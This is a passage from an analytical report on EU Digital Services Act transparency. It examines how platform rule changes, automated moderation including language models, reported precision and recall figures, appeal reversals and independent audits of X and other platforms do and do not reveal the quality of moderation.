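Meta announced another rule change in March 2026, saying it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, only when the content also contained signs of a threat. This change will be even harder to trace because none of the database's 17 categories is specific to such content.

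### Which version of the rule

A statement of reasons has no field for the version of the rule or software that the platform used. A platform could give either version in its free-text explanation, or link to a dated copy of its terms, but in late 2023 platforms almost never filled in the field for links.

The statement does include the date of the restriction, so a researcher can look up which rules the platform had published by then. The European Commission keeps a separate database of platforms' terms and conditions. Ranucci and colleagues, who took the policies for their study from this database, report that it stores successive versions of each document. The number of documents per service varied widely. TikTok Shop, for example, had 47 and Meta AI had one.

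Researchers can check the companies' own records against independent archives. Schneider's account of the hateful conduct rule comes from Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. *Regressive Tendencies* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes Meta's public log of the words it has added and deleted. With these sources, a researcher can usually establish the day a rule's wording changed.

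Matching by date still leaves some decisions uncertain. If a user posted an insult in December 2024 and Instagram removed it in February 2025, the statement would give both dates but not identify which version of the rule the insult broke. A platform may also publish new wording before its software and moderators apply it.

The published wording also leaves out part of the rule. Meta supplied examples to explain how to apply its new policy, and The Intercept (2025) reported that they draw fine distinctions between similar insults. Under these examples, users may call migrants no better than vomit, but a post saying that Muslims make its author want to throw up must be removed because it claims that the group causes sickness. Few readers of the public rule could have predicted this distinction, and if Meta changed it, an archive of public documents might not show the change.

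Software thresholds are even less visible. When Meta raised the confidence threshold for removals, it changed which posts stayed up without needing to edit its rules. A researcher who saw removals fall suddenly and found no edit in the archives could suspect a software change but not confirm it.

### Software that reads the rule

Conventional classifiers learn a rule from labelled examples. When the written rule changes, the company has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier before its decisions reliably follow the new wording. A company can instead give a language model the written rule along with a post and use it to classify whether the post breaks the rule, so editing the text can change the model's decisions.

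Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort passages from platforms' policies by giving it the categories' official definitions and 20 worked examples, without training it further. Editing a definition could have changed how the model sorted the same passages on its next run. A platform could apply the same technique to users' posts.

In May 2025 Meta reported that it had begun testing a related approach, using language models it had trained on its Community Standards, and that these were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. A model that learned the rules in training would normally need an update whenever the rules changed, unless it also received the current text with each post. By December 2025 Meta planned to move to more advanced models over the next few years, and in March 2026 it reported that it had begun to deploy them. According to the newsletter writer Drecksler (2026),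 Meta then cut its moderation staff for the EU from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900, in line with its plan to shift the work to AI.

If a platform gives its model the text of a rule, an edit to that text can affect removals the same day. A sudden change in the daily records on that date would be fairly good evidence of the edit's effect. But replacing the model without editing the text might cause an equally sudden change. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know which text and which model the platform used for each decision.

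Some of these decisions leave no public record. Meta uses language models to take posts out of its moderators' queues when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule. Those posts stay up, so the database would not show an increase in these decisions, even if the models began clearing posts that moderators would have removed.

Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence and expects its next reports to reflect this, which may cause another break in the series. If the models that measure prevalence miss the same violations as the models that remove posts, those violations will be missing from both the removal counts and the prevalence estimate.

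These models could still make it much easier to isolate the effect of a rule change. A platform could have one model apply the old and new versions of a rule to the same sample of posts, then count the decisions that differ. Outsiders can run the same comparison only on posts they have collected themselves.

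## Published accuracy figures and appeal outcomes

Platforms publish two kinds of figures on whether their automated decisions are right: the accuracy, precision and recall of their tools, and the number of decisions they reversed after users complained. Each company chooses what to measure and how, so the figures for tools are seldom comparable between platforms. Reversals can establish a minimum number of mistakes, but not an error rate.

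### What eight platforms reported

Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures that the eight large social networks reported for the second half of 2025. Most of the companies published their next reports in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, gives the share of checked items that must have broken the rules if a company took all three figures from one sample.

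| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of checked items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No share fits |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
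| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube, adverts | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

The companies all report high precision, which means they judged most of their automated removals to be justified. Recall varies far more. Facebook's tools caught about half of the rule-breaking content and Instagram's about three-quarters. YouTube's caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in users' content but nearly all violations in adverts.

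YouTube's recall of 0.0015 is hard to take literally. The company reported about 30 million own-initiative actions against user content in those six months. If software alone had taken even a tenth of them, that recall would mean users committed about 1.7 billion violations. YouTube may have counted only a narrow group of fully automated removals as caught, for example by treating a video that software found but a person removed as a miss. This is a guess, but a counting difference of this kind is more likely than software that misses 99.85% of violations.

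### Perfect accuracy with half the violations missed

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 1.00 even though its tools missed nearly half the violations. To see how this can happen with Facebook's precision and recall, suppose users publish a million posts and 5,000 of them break a rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed** | 2,600 | 108 | 2,708 |
| **Left up** | 2,400 | 994,892 | 997,292 |
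| **Total** | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Out of a million posts, the software catches 2,600 violations, misses 2,400 and removes 108 harmless posts. It handles 997,492 posts correctly, so its accuracy is 99.7%. Software that removed nothing would be 99.5% accurate, because only 5,000 of the posts are violations.

YouTube's figures for user content show the same effect in practice. About 1.1% of the items it checked broke the rules, so a tool that left everything up would have had an accuracy of 0.9892, the same accuracy YouTube reported.

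Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, showed that a poor filter can still score high on accuracy. They built a simple filter from ten keywords and tested it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which human annotators had labelled toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, even though it found only 33% of the toxic comments and 42% of what it removed was harmless.

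Precision is more informative, but it depends on what users post. If spammers added 10,000 crude adverts to the invented example and the software removed them all, precision would rise from 96% to 99%, even though the software would still have removed the same 108 harmless posts. A platform's precision can therefore improve between reports because the cases became easier.

### Which content the companies checked

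The last column of the table of reported figures comes from this formula:

share that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The numerator is the share of checked items that the software got wrong. The term in square brackets is the number of errors per rule-breaking item, counting both missed violations and harmless items removed. For TikTok, the calculation is 0.082 ÷ 0.085, or about 96%.

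In TikTok's sample, 96% of the posts broke its rules, a far higher share than anyone would expect across the whole platform, so TikTok must have drawn the sample mostly from content that software or users had already flagged. Unflagged violations would then have had little chance of entering the sample, and TikTok's recall of 0.938 would mean only that its tools removed most of the violations among flagged items. Pinterest's and X's samples, in which about three-quarters of items broke the rules, probably have the same limitation.

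Facebook's figures imply a sample in which violations were rare, as they are on the platform itself. Its recall of 0.52 may therefore come from a much wider search than TikTok's 0.938, so ranking the companies by recall could favor TikTok for searching less widely.

Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84, but these figures cannot all describe one sample. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 0.90, and rounding does not explain the difference. The company may have calculated the figures from different samples, or averaged the results of several countries or tools.

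A reader therefore needs the explanation of methods in each company's report before comparing any two rows of the table.

### Recall depends on what stayed up

Although the template asks for recall "for automatically removed content", a platform cannot calculate recall from that content alone. In the invented example, reviewers could check all 2,708 removed posts and find the 2,600 violations, but they would not know how many other violations the software had missed. For the same removed posts, recall would be 96% if the software had missed 100 violations and 9% if it had missed 26,000.

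A company that followed the template literally would report a recall of 1, because every violation among removed posts has been removed. None of the eight companies reported exactly 1, so they presumably also checked some content that their software had left up.

Checking that content properly is expensive because violations are rare in it. Suppose a company wants to estimate the share of left-up posts that break a rule, *p*, to within 20% of its true value and with 95% confidence. With a simple random sample, the number of posts that people would have to label is about:

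*n* = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

In the invented example, *p* is 0.24% and *n* is about 40,000 labels. Producing separate figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take nearly a million labels, and breaking those figures down by rule would take more.

Wei and colleagues propose stratified sampling to reduce the labeling work. A classifier scores all the posts left up by how likely they are to break the rule, and the company sorts them by score into groups of equal size. People label a small pilot sample from each group. They then label more posts, mostly from the groups where violations and harmless posts are most mixed, since a few labels are enough for a group that is almost all harmless. The company averages the groups' results, weighted by size. In simulations on the news comments, the best version needed as few as half the labels that random sampling did.

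People still decide which posts break the rule, so a poor classifier slows the method but doesn't bias the estimate. If the company used software to label the posts instead, the software's systematic errors would bias it.

Wei and colleagues also give a legal reason for reporting precision and recall separately. Wrongful removals interfere with people's freedom of expression, while missed hate speech leaves people exposed to discrimination. A single accuracy figure does not show how a platform has traded one kind of error for the other.

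An early draft of the template asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final version requires precision and recall, as the three researchers had recommended, but it does not specify what counts as a violation, a question they had also raised. The same tool can perform well when measured against a platform's rule on hateful conduct and badly when measured against a country's hate speech law.

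### Different measures under similar names

Before the common template, companies also chose their own names for these measures. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported a "specific accuracy" of 98.6% and an "error rate" of 1.4%. Comparing the two companies' software by these figures may be meaningless, even though Instagram's overturn rate is six times TikTok's error rate. An overturn rate normally counts decisions that the company later reversed, so it would depend on how many users complain and how readily the company reverses its decisions. TikTok's error rate is 100% minus its specific accuracy, and readers cannot tell from the name what the company checked.

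Some of this confusion continued after the template was introduced. According to Mobile Marketing Reads, TikTok stated in its report for late 2025 that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "later confirmed as accurate". That figure matches TikTok's reported precision of 0.976, but its reported accuracy was 0.918. The same article put TikTok's removals at about 112 million, 93.8% of them automated. At 97.6% precision, about 2.5 million of those automated removals would have been wrongful over the six months.

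Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) uses another measure, "global enforcement precision", which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision in the EU reports for late 2025 was 96% and 97%, so the global figures imply more than twice as many mistakes per hundred actions. The two sets of figures cover different periods and regions, and the global ones may include decisions made by people, so the gap doesn't mean the EU figures are wrong. It does show how much a company's published precision can depend on which decisions are included.

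### Figures by language

Very large platforms must break down their accuracy figures by language because software that works well in English may fail in Estonian. Trujillo and colleagues found that only four of the eight platforms did so. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven, although elsewhere in the paper they describe LinkedIn's figures as broken down by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

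Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of content, so it used countries as a substitute. This works poorly because Belgium's figures would mix Dutch, French and German, and German content would also appear under Germany and Austria.

Even when a platform reports accuracy for every language, it may be unclear who labelled the samples. The Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), counted the languages that each platform's moderators speak. LinkedIn had moderators for 12 official languages but reported accuracy for 22. Meta had moderators for 23, including one person for Maltese and two for Latvian, but reported accuracy for all 24. The companies may have hired other people to label the samples or translated the posts by machine. If they used machine translation, its errors could affect the figures meant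 to reveal weak performance in small languages.

### What complaints show

User appeals provide a separate kind of evidence. In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users contested roughly 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms overturned about 30% of them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites these totals from the European Commission.

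The total covers very different platforms. The table below uses the monthly averages that the Danish centre calculated for the second half of 2025. The last column compares six months of complaints with the own-initiative actions in the same companies' reports.

| Platform | Complaints per month | Complaints per month per million users | Complaints as a share of own-initiative actions |
|---|---|---|---|
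| TikTok | 2.51 million | 14,093 | 5.8% |
| Instagram | 1.41 million | 4,895 | 15.2% |
| Facebook | 1.08 million | 4,122 | 3.8% |
| X | 105,000 | 1,624 | 3.0% |
| YouTube | 67,000 | 139 | 1.3%, or 0.5% with adverts |
| Pinterest | 55,000 | 653 | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 25,000 | 446 | 3.7% |
| Snapchat | 21,000 | 219 | 0.6% |

The shares are rough because some complaints concern decisions from an earlier period, and because Article 20 also lets people who reported a post complain when the platform leaves it up. Even so, users left the great majority of decisions uncontested on every platform. Instagram's share may be high because many of its actions are against accounts, and losing an account gives a user more reason to complain than losing a comment.

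The share of contested decisions that a platform reverses can be higher than the share of all its decisions that were wrong, because people who believe a platform has wronged them are more likely to complain. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, 40,000 of them wrongful. If 20% of the wronged users and 2% of the other users complain, the platform receives 27,200 complaints. If it judges them all correctly, it reverses 8,000 decisions, or 29% of those contested, although only 4% of its removals were wrong.

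A much worse platform could have the same complaint record, so readers cannot use complaint records to tell the two platforms apart. If 100,000 removals were wrongful but only 8% of the wronged users complained, the platform would again reverse 8,000 decisions. With the same 19,200 unsuccessful complaints, its reversal rate would again be 29%.

Outside dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions more often, in 52% of closed cases. They reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025, while platforms receive millions of complaints each month. People who take a case that far are probably unusually determined or sure they are right, so the 52% is a poor guide to ordinary decisions. But it suggests that platforms wrongly reject some complaints, in which case their own reversals undercount their mistakes.

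### Reversals as a minimum number of mistakes

One response to these problems is to estimate how many wronged users don't appeal and scale up the number of reversals. Agarwal and colleagues, who all work at Meta, avoid that estimate. Their paper is purely theoretical. They start from the observation that each genuine reversal is a mistake the platform has admitted. The 8,000 reversals in the two invented cases are therefore a valid minimum number of mistakes for both platforms, whether the true number is 40,000 or 100,000.

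In their notation, *D* is the number of automated removals, *R* is the number that the platform later reversed on appeal, and *F* is the unknown number of wrongful removals. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, then:

*R* ≤ *F*

Who appeals affects only how far *R* falls below *F*. If few people appeal, *R* is a low and perhaps useless minimum for *F*, but it is still a valid one. It is also valid while appeals are still arriving, because later reversals can only raise *R*.

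Some reversals do not correct mistakes. A platform may restore a post as a goodwill gesture, or because the user supplied new evidence. Agarwal and colleagues write ε for the share of such reversals, which gives:

*F* ≥ (1 − ε) × *R*

Now suppose the platform has declared in advance that no more than a share *b* of its removals will be wrong. It has missed that target if:

(1 − ε) × *R* ÷ *D* > *b*

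In the paper's example, a platform makes one million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. These admitted mistakes are 4.7% of removals, which exceeds the platform's 3% limit. That conclusion would be wrong only if at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) were spurious, leaving no more than 30,000 real mistakes. A reader who doubts some of the reversals can still accept the conclusion without knowing exactly how many were spurious. The platform would also have crossed the limit when about 64% of the reversals had arrived, well before the six-month period for complaints ended.

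The result depends on several conditions:

- Every counted reversal must belong to one of the counted removals. A reversal in July of a removal in May belongs with May's removals.
- No removal may count as reversed twice.
- The appeal reviewer must apply the same version of the rule to the same evidence, and be no more lenient than the standard for the original decision.
- The reviewer must recognise real mistakes, apart from the share that ε allows for.
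- The platform must fix its target before it sees the results, and the target must apply to that particular set of removals.

A reversal shows that the original removal was a mistake only if both decisions applied the same version of the rule, and platforms keep editing their rules. If a platform relaxes a rule in January and then restores posts it removed in December, the restorations reflect the new rule, and counting them as mistakes made in December would overstate the errors. Neither the public total of reversals nor the reversal rate shows how many reversals resulted from rule changes.

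Comparisons can just as easily use removals and reversals that don't match. TikTok removed about 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8%, twice the share of wrongful removals implied by the precision TikTok reported in the EU. The difference doesn't show that either figure is false, because the worldwide figure covers only videos and includes removals by people, while the EU figure covers automated decisions about several kinds of content.

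### Why an audit does not settle it

Agarwal and colleagues show that comparing reversals with the precision a platform estimated from a reviewed sample tests the estimate, not the quality of the moderation. Suppose reviewers conclude from a sample, with 97.5% confidence, that at most 30,000 removals were wrong, and the platform then reverses 47,000. If those reversals all corrected real mistakes, at least 47,000 removals were wrong, so the reviewers' upper limit was too low. With a properly designed sample, that should happen at most 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the moderation is.

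The contradiction would therefore be evidence of a faulty review or mismatched records, but would not by itself show that the platform moderates badly. Moderation could also worsen from 1% wrongful removals to 10% without any contradiction, as long as the review measured the change correctly.

Instagram's figures show that such a contradiction could arise in practice. Its precision of 0.97 implies that 3% of removals were wrong, and its users filed complaints equivalent to 15.2% of its actions. If both figures covered the same decisions, a reversal rate above about 20% would contradict the precision figure. The average reversal rate across all platforms was 30%. But the precision figure covers only automatically removed content, while many of the actions were against accounts. Instagram would have to match each reversal to a decision covered by its precision figure before drawing any conclusion.

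### A ceiling on recall

The same reasoning gives a maximum for recall. When someone reports a post that the platform had left up, and the platform agrees and removes it under the same rule and evidence, it has admitted a miss. If *T* is the number of correct removals, *C* the number of these confirmed misses and δ the share of them that were not real misses, then:

recall ≤ *T* ÷ [*T* + (1 − δ) × *C*]

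If a platform makes a million removals and has 140,000 confirmed misses, its recall cannot exceed 87.7%, even if every removal was correct and every report was valid. A platform that promised 95% recall would miss that target if confirmed misses exceeded about 5.3% of removals, as they do here.

This upper bound requires a complete count of the violations the platform removed. If the count leaves out violations removed by another team or system, the bound will be too low. The ratio of misses to removals can also mislead, because narrowing a rule reduces removals and so raises the ratio even if enforcement has not changed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish the number of removals alongside the ratio.

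The public figures give an upper bound on recall that is too high to be of much use. Facebook reported about 172 million own-initiative actions in late 2025 and about 156,000 actions after legal notices. Counting every action after a legal notice as a miss gives a maximum recall of 99.9%, while Facebook itself reported 52%. User reports that do not allege illegality would add more misses, but the reporting template counts the resulting removals as own-initiative actions, so outsiders cannot separate them.

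### Why a clean result proves nothing

Reversals may stay below the limit because the platform moderates well or because its users don't complain. Pinterest's users contested about 0.2% of its actions. Even if Pinterest had reversed every contested action, the reversals would have been far below the 4% of removals that its own precision figure implies were wrongful, so the records could not have revealed a problem of that size.

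Agarwal and colleagues would classify some results as "uninformative" instead of clean. If users may appeal only 2% of removals, for example, reversals can't exceed a limit of 3% of removals, however bad the decisions are. They want platforms to state in advance how much the check must be able to detect for a result below the limit to count as meaningful.

Platforms also control much of what the check depends on. A company that rejects more complaints will have fewer reversals, even if its moderation has not improved. A confusing complaint form could have the same effect. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta does not give users a compliant way to challenge decisions, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Groups of users who complain less also get less protection from the check, so it cannot show whether moderation treats groups fairly.

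Mistakes can also stay hidden if a platform's software, appeal reviewers and quality checkers all apply the same wrong interpretation of a rule. The platform will then reject valid complaints, and its published precision will be too high.

### No target to test against

The minimum number of mistakes can show that a platform missed a target only if the platform has declared one. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the precision and recall they achieved, but not to promise any level beforehand. Facebook therefore broke no commitment with its recall of 0.52, and a platform whose precision fell from 0.97 to 0.90 could still comply with the reporting duty by publishing the new figure.

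Agarwal and colleagues add that the law does not specify how a company must calculate "accuracy". A company could define it as the share of decisions that it did not reverse after complaints. Complaint data could not then be used to check the figure, because the figure would be calculated from that data. An estimate from a reviewed sample does not depend on complaints, so a target based on it could be checked against reversals.

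They propose that platforms publish a precision and recall target in advance for a defined set of decisions, such as automated removals under one policy, in one language, over six months. They also propose publishing the number of removals, reversals and confirmed misses in that set. Most of the data other than the target, they note, is already available or nearly so.

They also warn that a company could choose a target too lenient to miss, or leave difficult decisions out of the measurement. Separate targets for every policy, language and market would be costly, and small markets would have too few decisions for reliable samples. They suggest requiring companies to publish their internal target and explain any change to it.

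According to this argument, the law is responsible for the gap, which is a convenient conclusion for Meta's employees to reach. But the mathematics is the same whoever wrote it, and no platform has to wait for the law to change. Meta already publishes its enforcement precision and holds the records of its reversals, so it could declare a target for its next report and run the check itself.

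## Audits by independent firms

Every very large platform must pay an outside firm to check its compliance with the Digital Services Act at least once a year. The auditors can ask for material that the public never sees, such as moderation logs, software and the reviewed samples used to calculate a platform's accuracy figures. In the published audits, they mostly use this access to check that procedures exist and that reports contain the required items. The audits offer little evidence on whether individual moderation decisions were right.

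### The terms of an audit

The platform chooses the auditor and signs the contract. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform to check before signing that the firm is independent and has the necessary expertise, and forbids it from influencing the firm's methods or conclusions. The Act bans fees that depend on the result and bars firms that sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months.

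Before the audit starts, the platform must describe its internal controls, which are the processes and checks it uses to ensure compliance. It must also hand over past measurements and the benchmarks it uses to judge its compliance. The auditor can then request any data it needs, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. It can request the same from contractors, who may hold moderation results or guidance for moderators.

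For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements. "Negative" means it did not comply, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute, and must explain any case where it cannot reach that level. When the law requires a platform to publish information, the auditor must also assess whether errors or omissions make that information misleading.

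A platform whose audit is not fully positive has one month to adopt a reply, called an audit implementation report. In it, the platform lists the changes it will make and gives a reason for each recommendation it rejects. It must publish the audit and the reply within three months of receiving the audit.

### X under two auditors

X is a useful case because it changed auditors between the first two rounds. FTI Consulting wrote X's *Independent Audit* (2024), which covers the year to 23 August 2024. The accounting firm BDO wrote *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), which covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The table compares the two firms' conclusions on the duties that produce the public data.

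| Obligation | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1): content of the transparency report | Negative | Positive |
| Article 17(1) to (3): giving users statements of reasons | Positive with comments | Positive |
| Article 17(4): clear and specific statements | Positive | Positive |
| Article 24(1): reporting disputes and suspensions | Negative | Positive |
| Article 24(5): filing statements in the database | Positive | Positive |
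| Article 42(1): a report every six months | First report late, second on time | Positive |
| Article 42(2): staff and accuracy by language | Details missing | Positive |

FTI reached a negative conclusion on Article 15(1) mainly because X's report lacked detail on why users complained and on its automated tools, including their accuracy and safeguards. FTI recommended a complaint form that captures more information, fuller disclosure about the tools, and accuracy figures for each language. X's published reply, the *TIUC DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2024), describes a matrix that assigns internal controls to every audited obligation, with documentation and quality checks.

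A year later, BDO found that X's report included the disputes and suspensions that FTI had found missing, and accuracy indicators for every official EU language. Disclosure seems to have improved, but none of the eleven steps that BDO lists for Article 15(1) examines the accuracy or error rate of the tools, one of FTI's main complaints. Under Article 42(2), BDO checked only that X had published the indicators. Trujillo and colleagues counted indicators for only seven languages in X's report for the next half-year. X may have reduced its coverage, or BDO may have accepted a format that the researchers would not have counted.

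BDO's conclusion on X's compliance with Article 14(1), which requires platforms to explain their moderation rules and tools, is contradictory. BDO labelled it "Positive" but wrote beneath the label that X "partially complied".

### Obligations without a conclusion

The first audits of other large platforms left some of the same duties unexamined. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 obligations on which the accounting firm EY reached no conclusion for Facebook. These include Articles 17(1) and 24(5), which require platforms to give users statements of reasons and to file them in the database, but not Articles 15 or 42. KPMG's audit of TikTok had six gaps, none of them in Articles 15, 17, 24(5) or 42.

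YouTube's first audit, also by EY, covered all four articles. Google's summary (2024) sorts the audited duties into compliance and partial compliance, and counts partial compliance as negative. A year later, the audit of the Google Play app store (Google, 2025) added a separate label for cases of partial compliance that the company had since corrected.

At Facebook and TikTok, the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion were under investigation by the European Commission. The auditors argued that the investigators might have evidence they lacked, so they could not be sure enough to reach a conclusion. BDO made the same argument in 2025 about ten of X's obligations. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to make this standard practice through their industry group, but FTI departed from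 it by issuing negative conclusions in areas under investigation.

Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip duties that are under investigation, and notes that EY credited Meta with full cooperation. An open investigation is a reason to test a duty more carefully, and FTI showed that an auditor can still reach a conclusion from its own evidence. The auditors' caution is understandable, since a regulator may later contradict them, but it leaves readers without an audit of the duties where they most need one.

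BDO gave X no negative conclusion on any obligation, but its overall opinion was "'Negative' (Qualified)" because it could not assess the ten obligations under investigation. Under the regulation, an auditor should give a negative opinion only after finding at least one breach. A reader who sees only the word "negative" therefore cannot tell whether the auditor found a breach or was unable to assess some obligations.

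*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that platforms had not yet published all the third-round documents. Those available include Pornhub's, in which FTI rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected its argument that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe alternatives. The repeated finding shows that a platform can receive a negative conclusion, publish its objections and continue as before unless a regulator intervenes.

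### What the auditors tested

FTI relied mainly on public information, written answers, internal documents and interviews with X's staff. It also created accounts, browsed, and went through notifications and settings to check the design of X's interface. It had planned more tests, but the X employees it needed were unavailable. It also gathered less evidence in some areas because X regarded information as commercially or legally privileged.

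BDO describes three techniques: asking staff, watching a process and inspecting records. For statements of reasons, it asked how X issues them, read the templates and confirmed that software automatically selects them and fills them in. It then examined what appears to have been a single notice sent to a user. Redactions hide the exact description, but BDO refers to "the enforcement notice" in the singular.

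The regulation requires auditors to justify the size of their samples, yet BDO's appendix on sampling gives no numbers. For each of the duties in the table, BDO also wrote that it had applied no materiality threshold, which is the size of error that would change a conclusion. The sample size matters a great deal. If an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen statements and finds no fault, the highest share of faulty statements that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

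maximum faulty share = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor checks a random sample of 300 statements of reasons and finds no flaws, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all statements are flawed. That limit rises to about 5% for a sample of 60 and to 95% for a single statement, so one flawless statement is almost no evidence about the rest. Inspecting the templates helps, because a missing complaint link in a template would affect every statement made from it. But a statement made from a flawless template can still give the wrong reason for removing a particular post.

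Some audits included a review of code. Holznagel reports that EY compared the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system, which chooses the videos that users see, with the parameters YouTube had published. Recalculation of reported totals is harder to find. BDO's appendix describes substantive testing as verifying the accuracy and completeness of transparency reports, but its steps for Article 15(1) establish only that each required item appears, and none describes recalculating a total from X's logs.

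*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing on the rules for advertising and recommender systems rather than moderation. It found that auditors tested the same obligations inconsistently and with little technical depth. The researchers attribute this to methods from financial auditing, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. Platforms' own explanations can also mislead auditors who rely on them. In earlier research cited in the paper, TikTok told test accounts that 34% of the videos it showed them were there because the accounts had commented on similar videos, although they had never commented.

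### X's statements: a positive audit and implausible data

FTI audited X and concluded that it met all the requirements of Article 24(5). X sent its statements to the database every hour, after several checks for personal data. FTI watched a live demonstration and wrote that "historical and log data confirmed compliance with this obligation".

Yet X's statements from that period included the implausible entries that Trujillo and colleagues found, in which X reported no automation and labelled almost everything as synthetic media.

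FTI and the researchers could both be right, because they answered different questions. Article 24(5) sets conditions only on delay and personal data, so a system that sent wrong entries every hour would satisfy its wording, and X was filing promptly by late 2023. But the regulation requires auditors to look for misleading errors in published information, and FTI describes no comparison between the entries and the decisions behind them. Its positive conclusion is therefore good evidence that X filed statements but weak evidence that they were accurate.

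Even the evidence on filing is flawed, because FTI explains how it reached assurance on Article 24(5) in the same words it uses for Article 24(3), which concerns user numbers. Both explanations describe a dashboard that tracks "this metric" and a figure that X could generate on demand. That description fits a count of users but not a stream of statements, so FTI probably copied the paragraph from one obligation to the other.

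BDO also rated X's compliance with Article 24(5) positive, after inspecting the hourly job that sends the statements and some of the statements themselves. The examination period ended on 30 June 2025, the day before X's eight-week gap in filing began, so the gap does not contradict the audit's conclusion, but it does show how quickly such a conclusion can go out of date. The gap may have occurred because X's filing software was not ready for the database's new labels, which also took effect on 1 July, but this is a guess based on the timing.

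BDO's report describes the Commission's investigations as of 29 August 2025, when the gap in filing had already lasted most of the summer. The published audit gave readers no warning of the gap. Each audit period must begin where the last one ended, so X's next auditor has to cover those weeks.

### Benchmarks from the audited company

The law does not define terms such as "timely" and "without undue delay", so auditors need a standard for applying them. Under the European Commission's audit rules, auditors should base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform itself uses. If a platform meets a weak benchmark, the auditor can criticise the benchmark, but this is grounds for a "positive with comments" conclusion, not a negative one.

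Some benchmarks are at least measurable. X defined "undue delay" in confirming receipt of a notice as more than seven days. Holznagel reports that Facebook allowed itself 72 hours to act on a well-founded complaint, and that it suspends people who frequently post illegal content only once they reach a seventh infringement in a year, and then for 24 hours.

Some of the definitions in BDO's audit of X are circular. The Act requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", which BDO defines as "Performed in accordance with X's policies". By that standard, X could satisfy the duty with a disproportionate policy as long as it followed the policy. For Article 24(5), BDO does not define undue delay, so readers cannot tell how late a statement would have to be to fail.

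The auditors reply that interpreting the law is not their job. BDO lists interpretations and benchmarks among X's responsibilities, and EY and Meta agreed that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel accepts that the audit rules are ambiguous but argues that the Act takes precedence and requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with the company's reading of it. On this view, auditors would sometimes interpret the same duty differently, as lower courts do, and their disagreement would help to settle what the duty requires.

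### Independence and redactions

The audited company also pays the auditor and can replace it. According to DSA Observatory, X dropped FTI after a critical audit, while the other platforms kept their auditors. FTI's replacement, BDO, reached more favourable conclusions, but this does not prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor, because X had a year to correct the faults that FTI found. Still, auditors that want to be rehired can see that a critical report might lose them a client.

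Both firms deny any conflict of interest. FTI stated that its fee did not depend on the result and that its team had done no other work for X in the previous 12 months. BDO stated that it provides X with other professional services, but only permitted ones. These declarations address direct conflicts, but the firms still have an incentive to keep a client. Solarova and colleagues mention compulsory rotation of firms and publicly funded auditors as alternatives that have received little attention.

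Platforms may remove confidential information from the public version of an audit if they send the full text to the regulators. In BDO's audit of X, the redactions often cover what the auditor inspected. The rules require the contract between X and BDO as an annex, but the public version shows only the word "CONFIDENTIAL". Some secrecy is reasonable, since spammers could use a detailed account of X's detection systems, but hiding the number of notices BDO checked would not protect anyone.

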